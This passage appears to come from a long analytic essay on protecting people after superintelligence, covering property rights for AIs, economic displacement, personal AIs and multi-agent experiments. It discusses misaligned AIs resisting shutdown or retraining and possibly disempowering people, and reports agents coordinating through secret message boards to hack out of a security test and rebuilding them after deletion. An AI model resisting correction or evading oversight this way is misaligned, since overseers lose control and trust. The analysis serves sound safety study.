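Even if robots need property law, they might not need to extend it to people. The usual argument that they would need to is that property is secure only while owners expect to keep it. If the fastest robots seized people's property because people were slow and useless, slower robots might wonder whether they were next. They would invest less and spend more on guarding what they had, which would leave the fastest robots worse off too.

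Suppose people own 4 per cent of all wealth and robots own the rest, and seizing people's share would frighten other owners enough to reduce the value of everything else by 1 per cent. The robots would gain 4 per cent of all wealth and lose about 1 per cent, so the seizure would pay. If people owned only 0.1 per cent, the robots would gain 0.1 per cent and still lose about 1 per cent. On this reasoning, people are safer when they own a smaller share.

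The weakest point in Hanson's argument is that the fear a robbery causes depends on who could be robbed next. In 1290 Edward I expelled the Jews from England, took their houses and claimed the debts that Christians owed them. Christian landowners had little reason to think they would be next, and English property law survived. The line between people and machines is at least as easy to draw as the line between two religions. If no robot could be classed as human, seizing human property might not frighten any robots, and then even small holdings would be worth taking.

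Elected governments have drawn such lines too. In 1942 the United States interned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them citizens, and many lost their farms and businesses. In 1988 Congress apologised and paid each survivor $20,000. Democracy did not prevent the injustice, and the amends were partial and came 46 years later, but survivors and their children could at least vote and campaign for them, which Hanson's retirees would be unable to do.

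Mixed ownership might make people harder to exclude. If people and AI systems held shares in the same companies through the same funds, seizing people's shares would disrupt the AI systems' own contracts. This would help for a while, but a superintelligence might need very little time to separate people's holdings from those of the AI systems.

An early reply to Hanson agreed that law matters more than values, but for a different reason. Almost everyone will have to live with AI that somebody else built. Outsiders can't easily tell what a machine cleverer than they are values, but they can more easily tell whether it has broken a simple rule. People already treat companies this way. An inspector can find out whether a firm gives its workers toilet breaks, but nobody could work out whether its policy on breaks is the best one by everybody's values. The reply conceded that if a single AI gained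 control of everything almost at once, its values would matter most.

In this version, people use law to control machines, so they need inspectors and courts with the power to punish. In Hanson's version, people eventually live under a law that the machines maintain. One of his readers asked why engineers who could make robots value obedience to the law couldn't also give them other good values. If engineers can't reliably do either, robots will respect property only when doing so is in their interest.

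### Peace through trade

Salib and Goldstein try to show how property rights could protect people. They consider AI systems that are roughly as capable as people, able to plan, and at least partly misaligned, so that they pursue some goals people don't want. Under current law, such a system belongs to the company that built it. The company will want to switch it off or retrain it, because a better-aligned replacement would be worth more. Either would stop the AI from achieving its goals, so it has reason to resist. The police and perhaps the army would then side with the company, which gives the AI a reason to disable people in general.

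They model this as a game between people and AIs. "Attack" means trying to disempower the other side permanently, which for people includes shutting the AIs down. The first number in each cell is the people's payoff and the second is the AIs'.

| | AIs attack | AIs leave people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **People leave AIs alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

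A side that attacks gets 1,000 instead of nothing if the other side also attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side is peaceful. In this prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1,000 when they could have had 3,000.

Several obvious remedies fail. Threatening to punish the AI adds little, because it already expects people to shut it down. A promise never to shut it down is hard to believe, since people could break it as soon as doing so benefited them. A peace treaty would not help either, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack.

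Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, much as companies can today. An AI could then trade a vaccine formula for computing time. If the buyer took the formula but withheld the computing time, a court could order the buyer to provide it. These deals are small enough for courts to enforce, and both sides gain from each one.

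In the 2024 draft of the article, Salib and Goldstein give each side 3 points per trade. A surprise attack earns 5,000 points but ends all future trade, so staying peaceful earns more after 1,667 trades. They also cite evidence that commerce reduces violence between people. There is less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other. In one experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany traded heavily with each other in 1914 and went to war anyway.

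Trade does not remove the danger even in the model. If each side expects the other to attack, attacking is still the best response. If trade would eventually bring each side 6,000 points, trading is the better choice only when the other side is more than 50 per cent likely to trade too. At 9,000 points, a 20 per cent chance is enough. Salib and Goldstein think law also helps here, because it gives both sides a shared expectation of peace.

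The result also depends on trade continuing. Suppose each trade has a one in a thousand chance of being the last. Each side can then expect about a thousand trades, worth 3,000 points in total, and a surprise attack is worth more. The payoffs are only illustrative, but with any payoffs, a high enough chance of trade ending would make peace irrational.

### What would people have to sell?

In *44 - Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), the podcaster Daniel Filan pressed Salib on this point. Filan argued that if both sides can see that AIs will one day have no use for people, they can also see that the AIs will attack then. People would therefore do better to attack before that day, the AIs would do better to attack before the people do, and so on back to the present, so war would start today. Salib agreed that a predictable end to trade in the near future would have this effect,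 and said people should be "medium worried" about such problems. He pointed out that the United States could easily seize Guatemala's resources but buys its coffee instead, because even an easy war costs something and trade can go on indefinitely.

Salib and Goldstein expect comparative advantage to keep people useful for longer than most forecasts suggest. Their example is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant would need an hour and would charge $300. The lawyer is faster, but doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she hires the accountant. Similarly, an AI that is better than people at everything might still pay them to maintain its servers if it had something much more valuable to do with its computing power.

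Whether property rights could protect people without democracy depends on what the AI is short of. If it is short of chips, it gains by hiring people, who don't need chips to live. If it is short of energy, people compete with it for that energy. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI might prefer to take over the world's power production and let people "starve in the dark".

Filan added that people could have a comparative advantage and still earn too little to live on. If an employer can rent enough computing power to replace an hour of a clerk's work for 10 cents, the clerk can't charge more than 10 cents for that hour. Human wages can stay high while computing power is scarce, but companies are spending enormous sums to make it plentiful. Filan also suggested that explaining a task to a person might take a very advanced AI more effort than doing the task itself. Salib conceded that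 all of this could happen, and said peace depends on neither side finding it obvious that trade will end.

Salib and Goldstein designed their scheme for AIs of "moderate power", although they think some superintelligent systems could qualify. An AI that could easily defeat people and gained nothing from trading with them would have no reason to respect their property. If the first candidates for rights are that strong, they write in their draft, "We are dead either way." Trade might keep the peace for part of the transition, but it would stop working when people were most vulnerable.

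Other critics think AI rights would be dangerous in themselves. *Thanks to Rights-Balancing, We Don't Need to Choose* quotes the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, who told the *Guardian* that giving AIs rights would mean "we're not allowed to shut them down". Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs the right to improve or copy themselves without oversight, and in their draft they expect people to override AI rights if AIs did something terrifying. They are probably right about that, but it weakens their case, because an AI that expects to lose its property whenever people get scared has less reason to count on thousands of future trades.

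They also ask whether AIs would need the vote to keep their property. American courts enforce the contracts of foreign companies and noncitizen immigrants, although neither can vote in federal elections. Few governments tax such outsiders so heavily that their property becomes worthless, because the country would lose the benefits of dealing with them. This is good evidence that people can own property securely without the vote. But these outsiders are safe largely because the host country benefits from them, and people may one day have nothing to offer.

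### Owning almost everything and still losing control

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that people could lose control of the economy even if they own nearly all the world's capital when the singularity begins and the law perfectly protects their property. He compares them to Europe's landed aristocrats, who owned most of the capital and ran most governments just before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats had the money for the huge investments that factories and railways needed, yet within one or two centuries they had become a minor force, often without any violence.

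One reason is that the most valuable kind of capital changed. Farmland earned a steady, well-understood return, while a good factory could grow much faster. Aristocrats could have protected themselves by investing in everything, but that is hard even today. An index fund buys shares only in companies already on the stock market, while much of the growth in a new industry comes from young private firms, some of which need little outside money.

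Owners also can't capture all the value that their property helps to create. A landlord knew roughly what a field would yield and could charge a rent that took nearly all the surplus. He didn't know what a factory on the same land might earn, so the factory's owner kept much of the profit. An AI system that finds a better use for rented chips could also keep much of the profit and invest it. If existing owners captured 90 per cent of each new wave of wealth, and each wave dwarfed all earlier wealth, the original owners would hold less than half of all wealth after seven waves.

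People could lose control of their companies even sooner than they lose ownership. Managers usually know far more about a company than its shareholders do, and the gap would be much wider if the managers were superintelligent. People might legally own companies whose decisions they couldn't understand.

This also weakens the standard theoretical case for leaving the economy to markets. That case rests on a well-known theorem that competitive markets are efficient under certain conditions, meaning that nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, shows that once AI systems act for people, the theorem holds only if, among other things, somebody prices or governs the harm done by AI agents that stray from their owners' wishes or manipulate people's choices. The model also starts with a decision about whose welfare counts, which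 a market can't make. And the theorem doesn't rule out poverty. An economy in which people starved could still be efficient if feeding them would leave some AI owner slightly worse off.

A small difference in growth rates can eventually shift almost all ownership. Suppose people start with 99 per cent of all wealth and AI systems with 1 per cent, and that human wealth grows at 25 per cent a year while AI wealth grows at 30 per cent. After *t* years, the ratio of human to AI wealth is 99 × (1.25/1.30)^*t*.

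| Years | Human share of all wealth | Human wealth compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1 |
| 50 | 93% | about 70,000 times |
| 100 | 66% | about 5 billion times |
| 150 | 22% | about 340 trillion times |
| 200 | 4% | about 24 billion billion times |

People lose their majority of the wealth after about 117 years. No economy could grow this fast for two centuries without reaching physical limits, but any lasting gap between the growth rates eventually has the same effect. The gap can arise even if people invest as well as AI systems do. If everyone earned 30 per cent but people spent a sixth of their returns on living while AI systems reinvested everything, human wealth would grow at 25 per cent.

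Whether a falling share of wealth would hurt people depends on what they wanted to buy. They could have much better medicine and as many manufactured goods as they liked. But land on Earth is limited, and if AI owners wanted it for data centres, people with 4 per cent of the world's wealth could outbid them for only a small part of it. People who already owned land might do better. The Grosvenor family owned fields on the edge of London that became Mayfair and Belgravia, and it has been able to stay among the richest families in Britain because the law let it keep the land.

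Millidge thinks people might live much better than today throughout this decline. He also expects their political power on Earth to last longer than their economic power, so welfare states could pass some of the new wealth on to them. Political institutions would then protect people after their property no longer gave them much influence. In the example, a tax of one sixth on the returns to AI-owned capital would slow that capital's growth to 25 per cent and keep the human share at 99 per cent, if a government could still collect it.

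Millidge would avoid the decline altogether by preventing the emergence of independent AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves. Salib and Goldstein's proposal would instead let AIs own the 1 per cent that eventually outgrows everything else. Their draft tries to limit the danger by attaching duties to the rights. The law could forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight, or to spend money on weapons or political influence, and could fine those that disobeyed. Owning property would give AIs something to lose, so courts could use fines to deter them from breaking the rules. But the courts would have to go on enforcing these duties as the AIs grew richer, and a fine large enough to deter an AI today might be too small to deter it later.

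### A frozen aristocracy, or a moon for everyone

Millidge worries about people as a group. The writer L Rudolf L, whose essay later became part of *The Intelligence Curse*, also worries about inequality among them. Today, talent is hard to buy. Jeff Bezos had billions when he founded the rocket company Blue Origin in 2000, but SpaceX, founded two years later, far outperformed it with a more talented and driven team. If AI could do all such work, anyone with enough money could buy as many copies of the best AI engineer as they wanted. Poor people could then no longer overtake rich ones by working harder or having better ideas.

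In Rudolf's best case, the world looks like a much richer but more unequal Norway, where everyone lives well and who matters depends on family wealth from before the transition. In a worse case, trillionaires hold unchecked power. Rudolf doubts that politics would reduce this inequality, because most large falls in inequality have come from war, revolution, state collapse or plague. His more fundamental worry is that citizens would lose their leverage.

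Scott Alexander (2025), in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, replied with eight reasons why inequality might not become permanent or might not matter. In some, property stops mattering because AI kills everyone or because benevolent AIs take charge and gradually reduce inequality. Others rely on abundance. If there are only 3,000 billionaires but 400 billion stars in the galaxy, the billionaires might have to compete for settlers by offering good living conditions, or they might live on their own planets and never meet anyone poorer. People might also spend their lives in virtual worlds where a basic income could buy almost anything.

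Large families could divide fortunes among many heirs, but Alexander doubts this would matter much, because some rich people would have few children. He also points out that inequality between generations could exceed today's inequality between rich and poor. If investments returned a thousandfold in the first year, someone who saved $25,000 of a $50,000 basic income would have $25 million a year later, and anyone born after the boom might never catch up.

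Alexander finds it "pretty likely" that voters would tax great fortunes more heavily. Voters tolerate these fortunes today because capitalism needs rewards for enterprise, but they might be less patient with immortal plutocrats who no longer contribute anything. If they taxed wealth until it grew more slowly than the economy, great fortunes would shrink as a share of the total. This requires a government that still answers to voters and is stronger than the people it taxes. Alexander therefore suggests working to keep government democratic, and proposes asking AI companies to make their models obey the US government over the company when the two conflict. As with robot soldiers, the instruction would have to specify whose orders to follow when the president and the courts disagree.

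Alexander also describes a private way to share the wealth. OpenAI once limited its investors' returns to a hundred times their investment, with any further profit going to a non-profit body. Alexander feared that the company's plans to restructure would end this, and in October 2025 it did drop the limit, though its charitable foundation kept about a quarter of the shares. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, both elected officials, negotiated conditions before allowing the change. The company's promise to share its profits therefore depended on the law and on the officials who enforced it.

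In a later essay, *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Alexander makes fun of well-off people in Silicon Valley who fear joining a "permanent underclass" unless they get rich soon. He thinks most futures end in either annihilation or plenty for all. Dario Amodei has pledged to give away 10 per cent of his wealth, so even in the few futures where a handful of oligarchs own everything, Alexander argues, such people would at worst own a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. He would rather they spent these years doing something worth remembering.

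The arithmetic behind the joke is sound. Rudolf calculates that if American billionaires became about 70,000 times richer, 1 per cent of their wealth would be enough to give everyone on Earth $500,000. In the example above, human wealth grows that much in 50 years. Mass poverty would then require nearly all the rich to be indifferent or powerless.

But a moon that depends on a pledge is not much of a property right, because the recipient can't sue if the donor backs out, and the donor could attach conditions to the gift. One reader of Rudolf's essay thought Alexander's relied too heavily on rich people caring about distant strangers. That kind of altruism depends on culture, which superintelligence might change unpredictably.

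### Who would enforce the law?

Property is only as secure as the institution that enforces it. If a human government enforces property rights, Olson's problem applies again, because nobody can make an autocrat keep a promise to respect property. If AI systems enforce them, people have to hope that excluding them never serves those systems' goals. Either way, the enforcer holds power that property owners can't match, so property rights can't replace political institutions.

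Unelected institutions can protect property rights. Singapore and colonial Hong Kong protected contracts well without free elections, and an alliance of AI systems that needed shared laws might do the same. But the rulers of both places had an incentive to protect contracts because they needed investors, and those who hope for similar protection after a singularity have to explain what would replace that incentive.

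People who own nothing need more than good property law. By the usual estimates, the poorest half of the world's adults hold only about 2 per cent of its wealth. Even if a court protected everyone's holdings perfectly, many of them would have almost nothing except a vote, and without democracy they might not have that.

A government could spread ownership in advance. The United States has made a very small start with a law that puts $1,000 in an investment account for each American baby born from 2025 to 2028. At the 25 per cent growth rate in the example, the account would be worth about $70 million by the child's fiftieth birthday. Most of the world's people, including American adults without savings, would get nothing from this scheme. A larger version could also protect democracy, because people with investments would depend less on payments that a hostile government could withhold. They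 would still need courts that could stop the government from taking the investments.

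## Would giving everyone their own AI keep people safe?

Unlike land or shares, an AI might be able to defend its owner. If everyone had a superintelligence that worked only for them, it could spot a fraudulent contract, block a hacker or catch an official breaking the law. People who favour this idea expect rival AIs to restrain one another, as rival companies and politicians do today, so they don't rely on the AIs being kind.

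### Setting AIs on one another

The science-fiction writer David Brin made this case in WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* (2023). Brin argues that powerful people have always used new technologies to prey on everyone else, and that only competition with other powerful people has restrained them. He says markets, science, democracy, courts and sports all work this way, and that "flattened reciprocal competition is the only thing that ever has worked". He says only other AIs will soon be fast enough to catch an AI that cheats. He therefore proposes to "sic them on each other", and to give more memory or processing power to an AI that exposes another's misconduct.

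This only works if someone can be held responsible. An AI that can make a million copies of itself could disown any copy that got caught. Brin therefore proposes in WIRED that every powerful AI keep a "soul kernel", an identifying core stored in one particular piece of hardware. Customers and other AIs would check an AI's kernel before doing business with it, and refuse if it had none. An AI that lost its kernel in a lawsuit would have to find another trusted host or operate as an outlaw.

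Brin doesn't expect competition to replace politics. In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, Brin (2023) agrees with a reader that competitive games need rules and referees, and describes politics as the way people settle on them. Most of Brin's examples have a referee. Lawyers argue in front of a judge, and companies that fix prices can end up in court. The history is good evidence that competition works within institutions, but much weaker evidence that it could work without them. Brin admits that some AIs will still cheat, but says "there comes a point when you must trust your children". Brin (2026) also counts child-rearing among the tools for aligning AI.

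In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* (2025), Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, looked forward to "everyone having a personal superintelligence that helps you achieve your goals". He contrasted this with the aim of others in the industry, who he said wanted to use superintelligence to automate all valuable work and have humanity "live on a dole of its output".

A year later, in *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg turned the idea into an argument about safety. He says no single superintelligence could be good to everyone, because people's values conflict. He would rather have as many people and businesses as possible own AIs that "check and compete with each other". If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, Zuckerberg argues, courts would be fairer than they are now, because rich people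 could no longer buy better representation.

But a lawyer is useful only if there is a judge whom both sides obey. The lawyers also have to be about equally good, and Meta's plan doesn't ensure this. Zuckerberg promises free versions for billions of people, along with an auction for extra computing power. A company that could buy a million times as much computing power as a tenant would probably still have the better lawyer.

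In Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023), the writer Wolf Tivy argues that rivalry will arise whether or not anyone plans it, because taking over the world is "fatal" to whoever does it. A singleton, a single agent in control of the world, would have to keep its values and keep acting as one agent. But it would change the world so much that its values stopped making sense, as the American idea of liberty has become less clear since the eighteenth century. It would also need specialised parts, like a government's ministries, with interests of their own. With no outside enemy to unite them, these parts would fight over power.

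As evidence, Tivy cites the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which spent about twenty years looking for a mathematical design for an agent whose values would provably stay fixed, and then gave up. Tivy thinks Kurt Gödel's theorems about what a formal system can prove about itself suggest that no such design exists. But a dictatorship can last for centuries without being provably stable, and its eventual collapse doesn't help the people who die under it. Tivy doesn't expect people to do well among competing AIs either. He writes that artificial general intelligence, if it works, "will cause human extinction". Even if he is right that no AI can rule the world for long, people could still die in the fighting between AIs.

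### Protection for hire

Libertarians argued about competing protectors long before AI could be one. In *The Machinery of Freedom* (1973), David Friedman asked what would happen if people bought protection from private agencies and there were no state police. Suppose Ann's agency accuses Bob of stealing her television, and Bob's agency says he is innocent. The agencies could fight, but guards want more pay for dangerous work, and customers don't want to pay for battles. It is cheaper for the agencies to agree in advance on a private judge and accept the verdict.

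Friedman acknowledged that this depends on how many agencies there are. Two or three agencies protecting the whole United States could join forces and become a government, but if there were 10,000, the customers of any agency that tried to become a government could hire another one to protect them from it.

The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that the number of private protection agencies would shrink by itself. An agency that always loses to your neighbour's can't protect you from your neighbour, whereas a car that is slightly slower than your neighbour's still gets you to work. If one of two agencies usually wins their fights, the loser's customers will switch to it. If each wins close to its own headquarters, each will end up ruling its own district. If they are evenly matched, they will tire of fighting and agree to obey a common court, which makes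 them parts of one system. In every case, nearly everyone in a given area ends up under a single authority.

This dominant agency would stop outsiders from punishing its customers by methods it considered unreliable. Outsiders could no longer enforce their own rights, so Nozick thought the agency would owe them compensation, most simply by protecting them too. It would then be a minimal state, which protects everyone in its territory against violence, theft and fraud, enforces contracts and does little else. Nozick argued that such a state could arise without anyone planning it and without violating anyone's rights.

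If Nozick is right, people who give up on elected government and hire protectors still get a government, but one that nobody voted for and in which they may have no say. Their only assurance of fair treatment is the dominant agency's moral duty, which no one is strong enough to enforce.

AI would probably make this happen faster. A security firm that wants to double in size has to recruit and train guards, but an AI company only has to buy chips and run more copies. It doesn't have to pay the copies extra for dangerous work, which weakens Friedman's reason for expecting agencies to go to a judge instead of fighting. A company whose AI helps design better AI could also keep extending its lead. The Icelandic chieftaincies took about three hundred years to fall into a few hands. Only a handful of companies can already build the strongest AI models, which is much closer to Friedman's two or three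 agencies than to his 10,000.

Other factors make it harder for one AI company to dominate. Customers can switch from one AI to another in minutes, while a new security firm has to hire guards before it can protect anyone. Chips are scarce, which limits how far a leading company can expand, and if it bombs a rival's data centre, it destroys chips it wanted to capture. But the freedom to switch protects people only if another provider can hold off the one they are leaving.

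### Releasing AI in small steps

Dickens has a plan to keep any one developer from pulling too far ahead. Everyone first gets a personal assistant that is smart but not superintelligent. Developers then build a slightly better model that still couldn't defeat all the older models combined. Everyone gets the new model, and the process repeats. A developer who kept a new model for itself would risk a conflict with the rest of the world, which it would lose.

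A hypothetical example shows how small the steps would have to be. Suppose an AI owner's strength is its computing power multiplied by its model's effectiveness per unit of computing power. If a developer has a share *c* of the world's computing power and a model *m* times as effective as everyone else's, its strength is *cm* and everyone else's combined strength is 1 − *c*. The developer therefore wins if *m* is greater than (1 − *c*)/*c*.

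| Developer's share of computing power | How much better its model must be if everyone else unites | If only half of the others' computing power joins the fight |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | more than 19 times | more than 9.5 times |
| 20% | more than 4 times | more than 2 times |
| 40% | more than 1.5 times | more than 0.75 times |

The figure of 0.75 means that a developer with 40 per cent of all computing power could win with a worse model than everyone else's if half of its opponents stayed out of the fight. Many of them might stay out, because each country would rather let others do the fighting, and the developer could offer some of them a share of the winnings.

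Everyone else also has to find out about new models in time. A model 2.5 times as effective as the last one would be a safe step for a developer with 20 per cent of the computing power. But if the developer secretly built two such models in a row and released neither, its AI would be 6.25 times as effective as everyone else's, and it could beat all of them combined.

For reasons like these, Dickens thinks the plan still needs a binding international agreement, including a ban on recursive self-improvement. Even so, Dickens gives the gradual approach only "maybe a 1–10% chance" of getting around the problem that whoever builds a superintelligence may refuse to share it, and doubts that the approach would help stop people from misusing AI. Dickens would prefer a treaty to pause AI development and doubts that a treaty to spread AI slowly would be any easier to get. Either treaty would need an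 authority that could stop the strongest developer, so the gradual plan wouldn't leave people to fend for themselves.

The plan would also do little for anyone who can't use an AI. Dickens points out that nobody will give every factory-farmed chicken a superintelligent assistant. Young children and people with severe dementia have a similar problem, since somebody else would have to instruct their AIs.

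### How far behind are the public's models?

People can resist a developer only if their own AIs keep working when the developer wants them to stop. Most people use AI that runs on a company's computers, and the company can cut them off. Open-weight models are harder to take away. Their makers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with suitable hardware can keep and run a copy.

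The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a closed model first reached the score of each leading open one. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 on an index where the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. A closed model had first reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, which uses a different index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

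The true gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models trailed by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions, but by eight to ten months on private ones. A model can do well on a public test because its training data included the questions. All these comparisons leave out unreleased models, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

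As Cotra warned, a gap of a few months would matter far more if AI greatly sped up research. Even today, few people could run the best open models themselves. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights, far too many for an ordinary laptop, so most of its users would have to rent computers from a company that could turn them off. Open weights therefore protect universities, companies and governments with their own data centres better than they protect individuals.

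### When one attacker is enough

Even if everyone had an equally good AI, some people might not fear retaliation. Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. We were lucky that nuclear weapons require scarce materials and large factories. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Some people would have done it, and cities might have become impossible to live in.

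Bostrom argues that if technology keeps advancing, we will eventually discover a "black ball", a technology that will very probably devastate our civilisation unless the world has become much better at preventing crimes and at cooperating between countries. Today, police can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and a few people would like to cause mass destruction. Personal superintelligence could increase this danger by helping people discover a black ball and then explaining to everyone how to use it.

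Even a very small number of people who wanted to use a personal superintelligence for mass murder would matter. If one person in 100 million wanted to, there would be about 80 of them in the world. If each had a 1 per cent chance of getting past everyone else's defences, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.99⁸⁰, or 55 per cent. To bring that down to 1 per cent, the defences would have to stop all but about one attempt in 8,000.

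Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, takes this problem seriously but still wants to spread power widely. In *d/acc* (2025), he observes that any decentralised, democratic or liberal order "thrives best when defense is easy". Where attack is easy, he expects a war of all against all, followed by rule by the strongest. He therefore wants inventors to concentrate on technology that protects people. In a story set in 2042, a dangerous new virus appears in a city that already has air filters and pocket air testers. Within weeks, people can download open-source instructions for making a vaccine. About 60 per cent of people take simple precautions, such as staying home after a positive test, and the virus disappears in two months without anyone being forced to do anything.

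Building filters and testers doesn't require much trust in governments, and they would be useful even if Bostrom were wrong about black balls. But filters and masks can stop the virus Buterin describes, and attackers with superintelligence could look for a virus that gets past them.

Attackers have other advantages. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October 2026 that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The defenders had already found and repaired the flaws, but publishing the repairs helped attackers work out where the flaws were. Faster software updates would give attackers less time, but people's immune systems are much harder to update.

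Zuckerberg replies that open-source software has proved more secure because more people look for its flaws, and he expects superintelligence eventually to make most of the world's code verifiably secure. Until then, he wants the police and the armed forces to have much more computing power than criminals, and in some cases better models. He also wants AI companies to give the government early versions of new models so that it can protect important systems before the public gets access. These precautions are sensible, but they rely on a government far stronger than the people it polices. Citizens' AIs could not provide this protection just by balancing one another.

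Buterin makes a similar concession. If legal liability for harm weren't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two, to give people time to prepare. In one version, industrial AI chips would keep working only if three major international bodies, at least one of them with no links to the military, all signed an approval every week. The approval would cover every chip or none, so the bodies couldn't shut down one country's computers and spare another's. That would limit their power, but people would still have to trust them with the ability to shut down all the chips.

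### Whose side would the AIs be on?

Even AIs that faithfully serve their owners could draw those owners into terrible conflicts. Dickens worries about wars, revenge and AIs that threaten torture to make other AIs comply. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* suggests that AIs able to read one another's code might find it easier to trust each other's promises. That ability would also make their threats easier to believe.

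Suppose two AIs are dividing 100 units of some resource. If one can prove that it will start a fight unless it gets 80, a flexible opponent does best to accept the other 20. Owners would then have a reason to make their AIs inflexible. But if both AIs are committed to getting 80, they will fight. People face this problem too, but they can usually back down, while an AI programmed never to back down could not.

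Competition could also favour ruthless AIs even if no one wanted them. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues this in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Evolution needs only variation, inheritance and differences in how well the variants spread, and AI systems have all three. Suppose a landlord tries ten AI negotiators and keeps the one that gets the highest rents, without knowing that it lies to tenants. Other landlords copy the choice because they are losing money. After a few rounds, most rental AIs lie, although no landlord intended this.

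Selection doesn't have to produce ruthlessness. People bred friendly dogs from wolves, and courts can make fraud unprofitable. Brin would steer selection by letting AIs reproduce only if they behaved benevolently, but somebody would have to judge their behaviour and stop those that failed from copying themselves. Hendrycks suggests an "AI Leviathan", a group of cooperative AIs strong enough to restrain the selfish ones. The name comes from the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who thought people could escape constant war only by submitting to a common ruler. An AI Leviathan might well keep the peace, but ordinary people's AIs would be too weak to restrain it if it treated people badly.

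The balance would also fail if the AIs sided with one another against their owners, because Brin's idea depends on AIs acting as informers. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents set up secret message boards during a security test and used them to coordinate hacking their way out. When OpenAI found and deleted the boards, the agents made new ones. This shows that AI agents can organise without their owner's knowledge, but it isn't a direct test of Brin's idea, because the agents all came from one company and were not rivals with different owners.

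Zuckerberg draws a more hopeful lesson from the same incident, in which the agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. He says companies dealing with the attack relied on widely available open models to repair security flaws. Platformer, whose author's fiancé works at Anthropic, objects that Zuckerberg treats safety as a question of who has AI, when it also matters whether anyone can control it. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reported that one of Meta's own models had hacked another company days before Zuckerberg's essay came out.

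Platformer's objection seems right. Spreading AI widely could help against a tyrant with an obedient AI, because other people's AIs could resist. But if the AIs don't obey anyone, spreading them widely only increases the number that nobody controls.

### Experiments with rival agents

Researchers can study how today's AI agents behave in groups, though they can't test a society of superintelligences. In 2024, Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced GovSim, a set of simulations in which AI agents live off a shared resource. In one simulation, five agents fish in a lake that holds 100 tons of fish. Every month each agent privately decides how much to catch, and the remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. If each agent takes 10 tons, 50 remain and the lake fills up again. If one takes 30 tons while the others take 10 each, only 30 remain, which double to 60. If they all try to catch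 the same amounts the next month, they need 70 tons, so they empty the lake.

Most of the models that Piatti and colleagues tested used up the resource, and even the best kept it going in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Those models were much weaker than today's, so their failures are poor evidence of what current AI can do. But the lake is still a useful test. *Social Priors* (2026) replaced one of the five agents with a more cooperative or a more selfish one and found that this changed how the whole group fared.

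Agents that are too similar can also do badly. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 GPT agents chose between two roads after seeing a routing tip. When the tip came with a warning that others might follow it, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. Average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. The warning shifted the choices of agents from two other model families in the same direction, but they did not all get stuck on one road. In mixed groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the agents took 80 minutes on average and the people took 44.

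*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) found the same kind of herding in a simpler setting. Nine agents each had a job to place with one of two services, one with room for six jobs and the other for two. In all 24 runs in which the agents saw the same record of an earlier success, every agent chose the larger service, so they completed six jobs per run when they could have completed eight.

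Personal AIs would probably be copies of a few models, so a billion owners would not guarantee a billion independent judgments. If most of the AIs make the same mistake in the same situation, few will be in a position to correct it. Zuckerberg partly anticipates this problem when he says that the balance would be stronger if several companies built models with different values.

The closest test of personal AI is *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), which compared one agent serving a whole group with teams in which each person had their own agent. Requests competed for something scarce, and the team agents could usually message each other. Across 77 scenarios, the shared agent did better on average in all four settings. The table gives the results for one of the models, Claude Opus 5.

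| Setting | Measure | One agent for everyone | One agent each | What helped the teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 16 researchers share a computing budget | Value of finished work, compared with the best possible | 64% | 30% | A lead agent told to rank jobs by value |
| Four programmers need to merge their code before a deadline | Value of merged code, compared with the best possible | 92% | 81% | Telling every agent the release manager's priorities |
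| Urgent patients need appointments at a full clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | Strict instructions about booking |
| 4 to 16 people order food or book a trip together | Whether the group honours one person's request | About twice as often as the team | | Blocking payment until the agent has read its messages |

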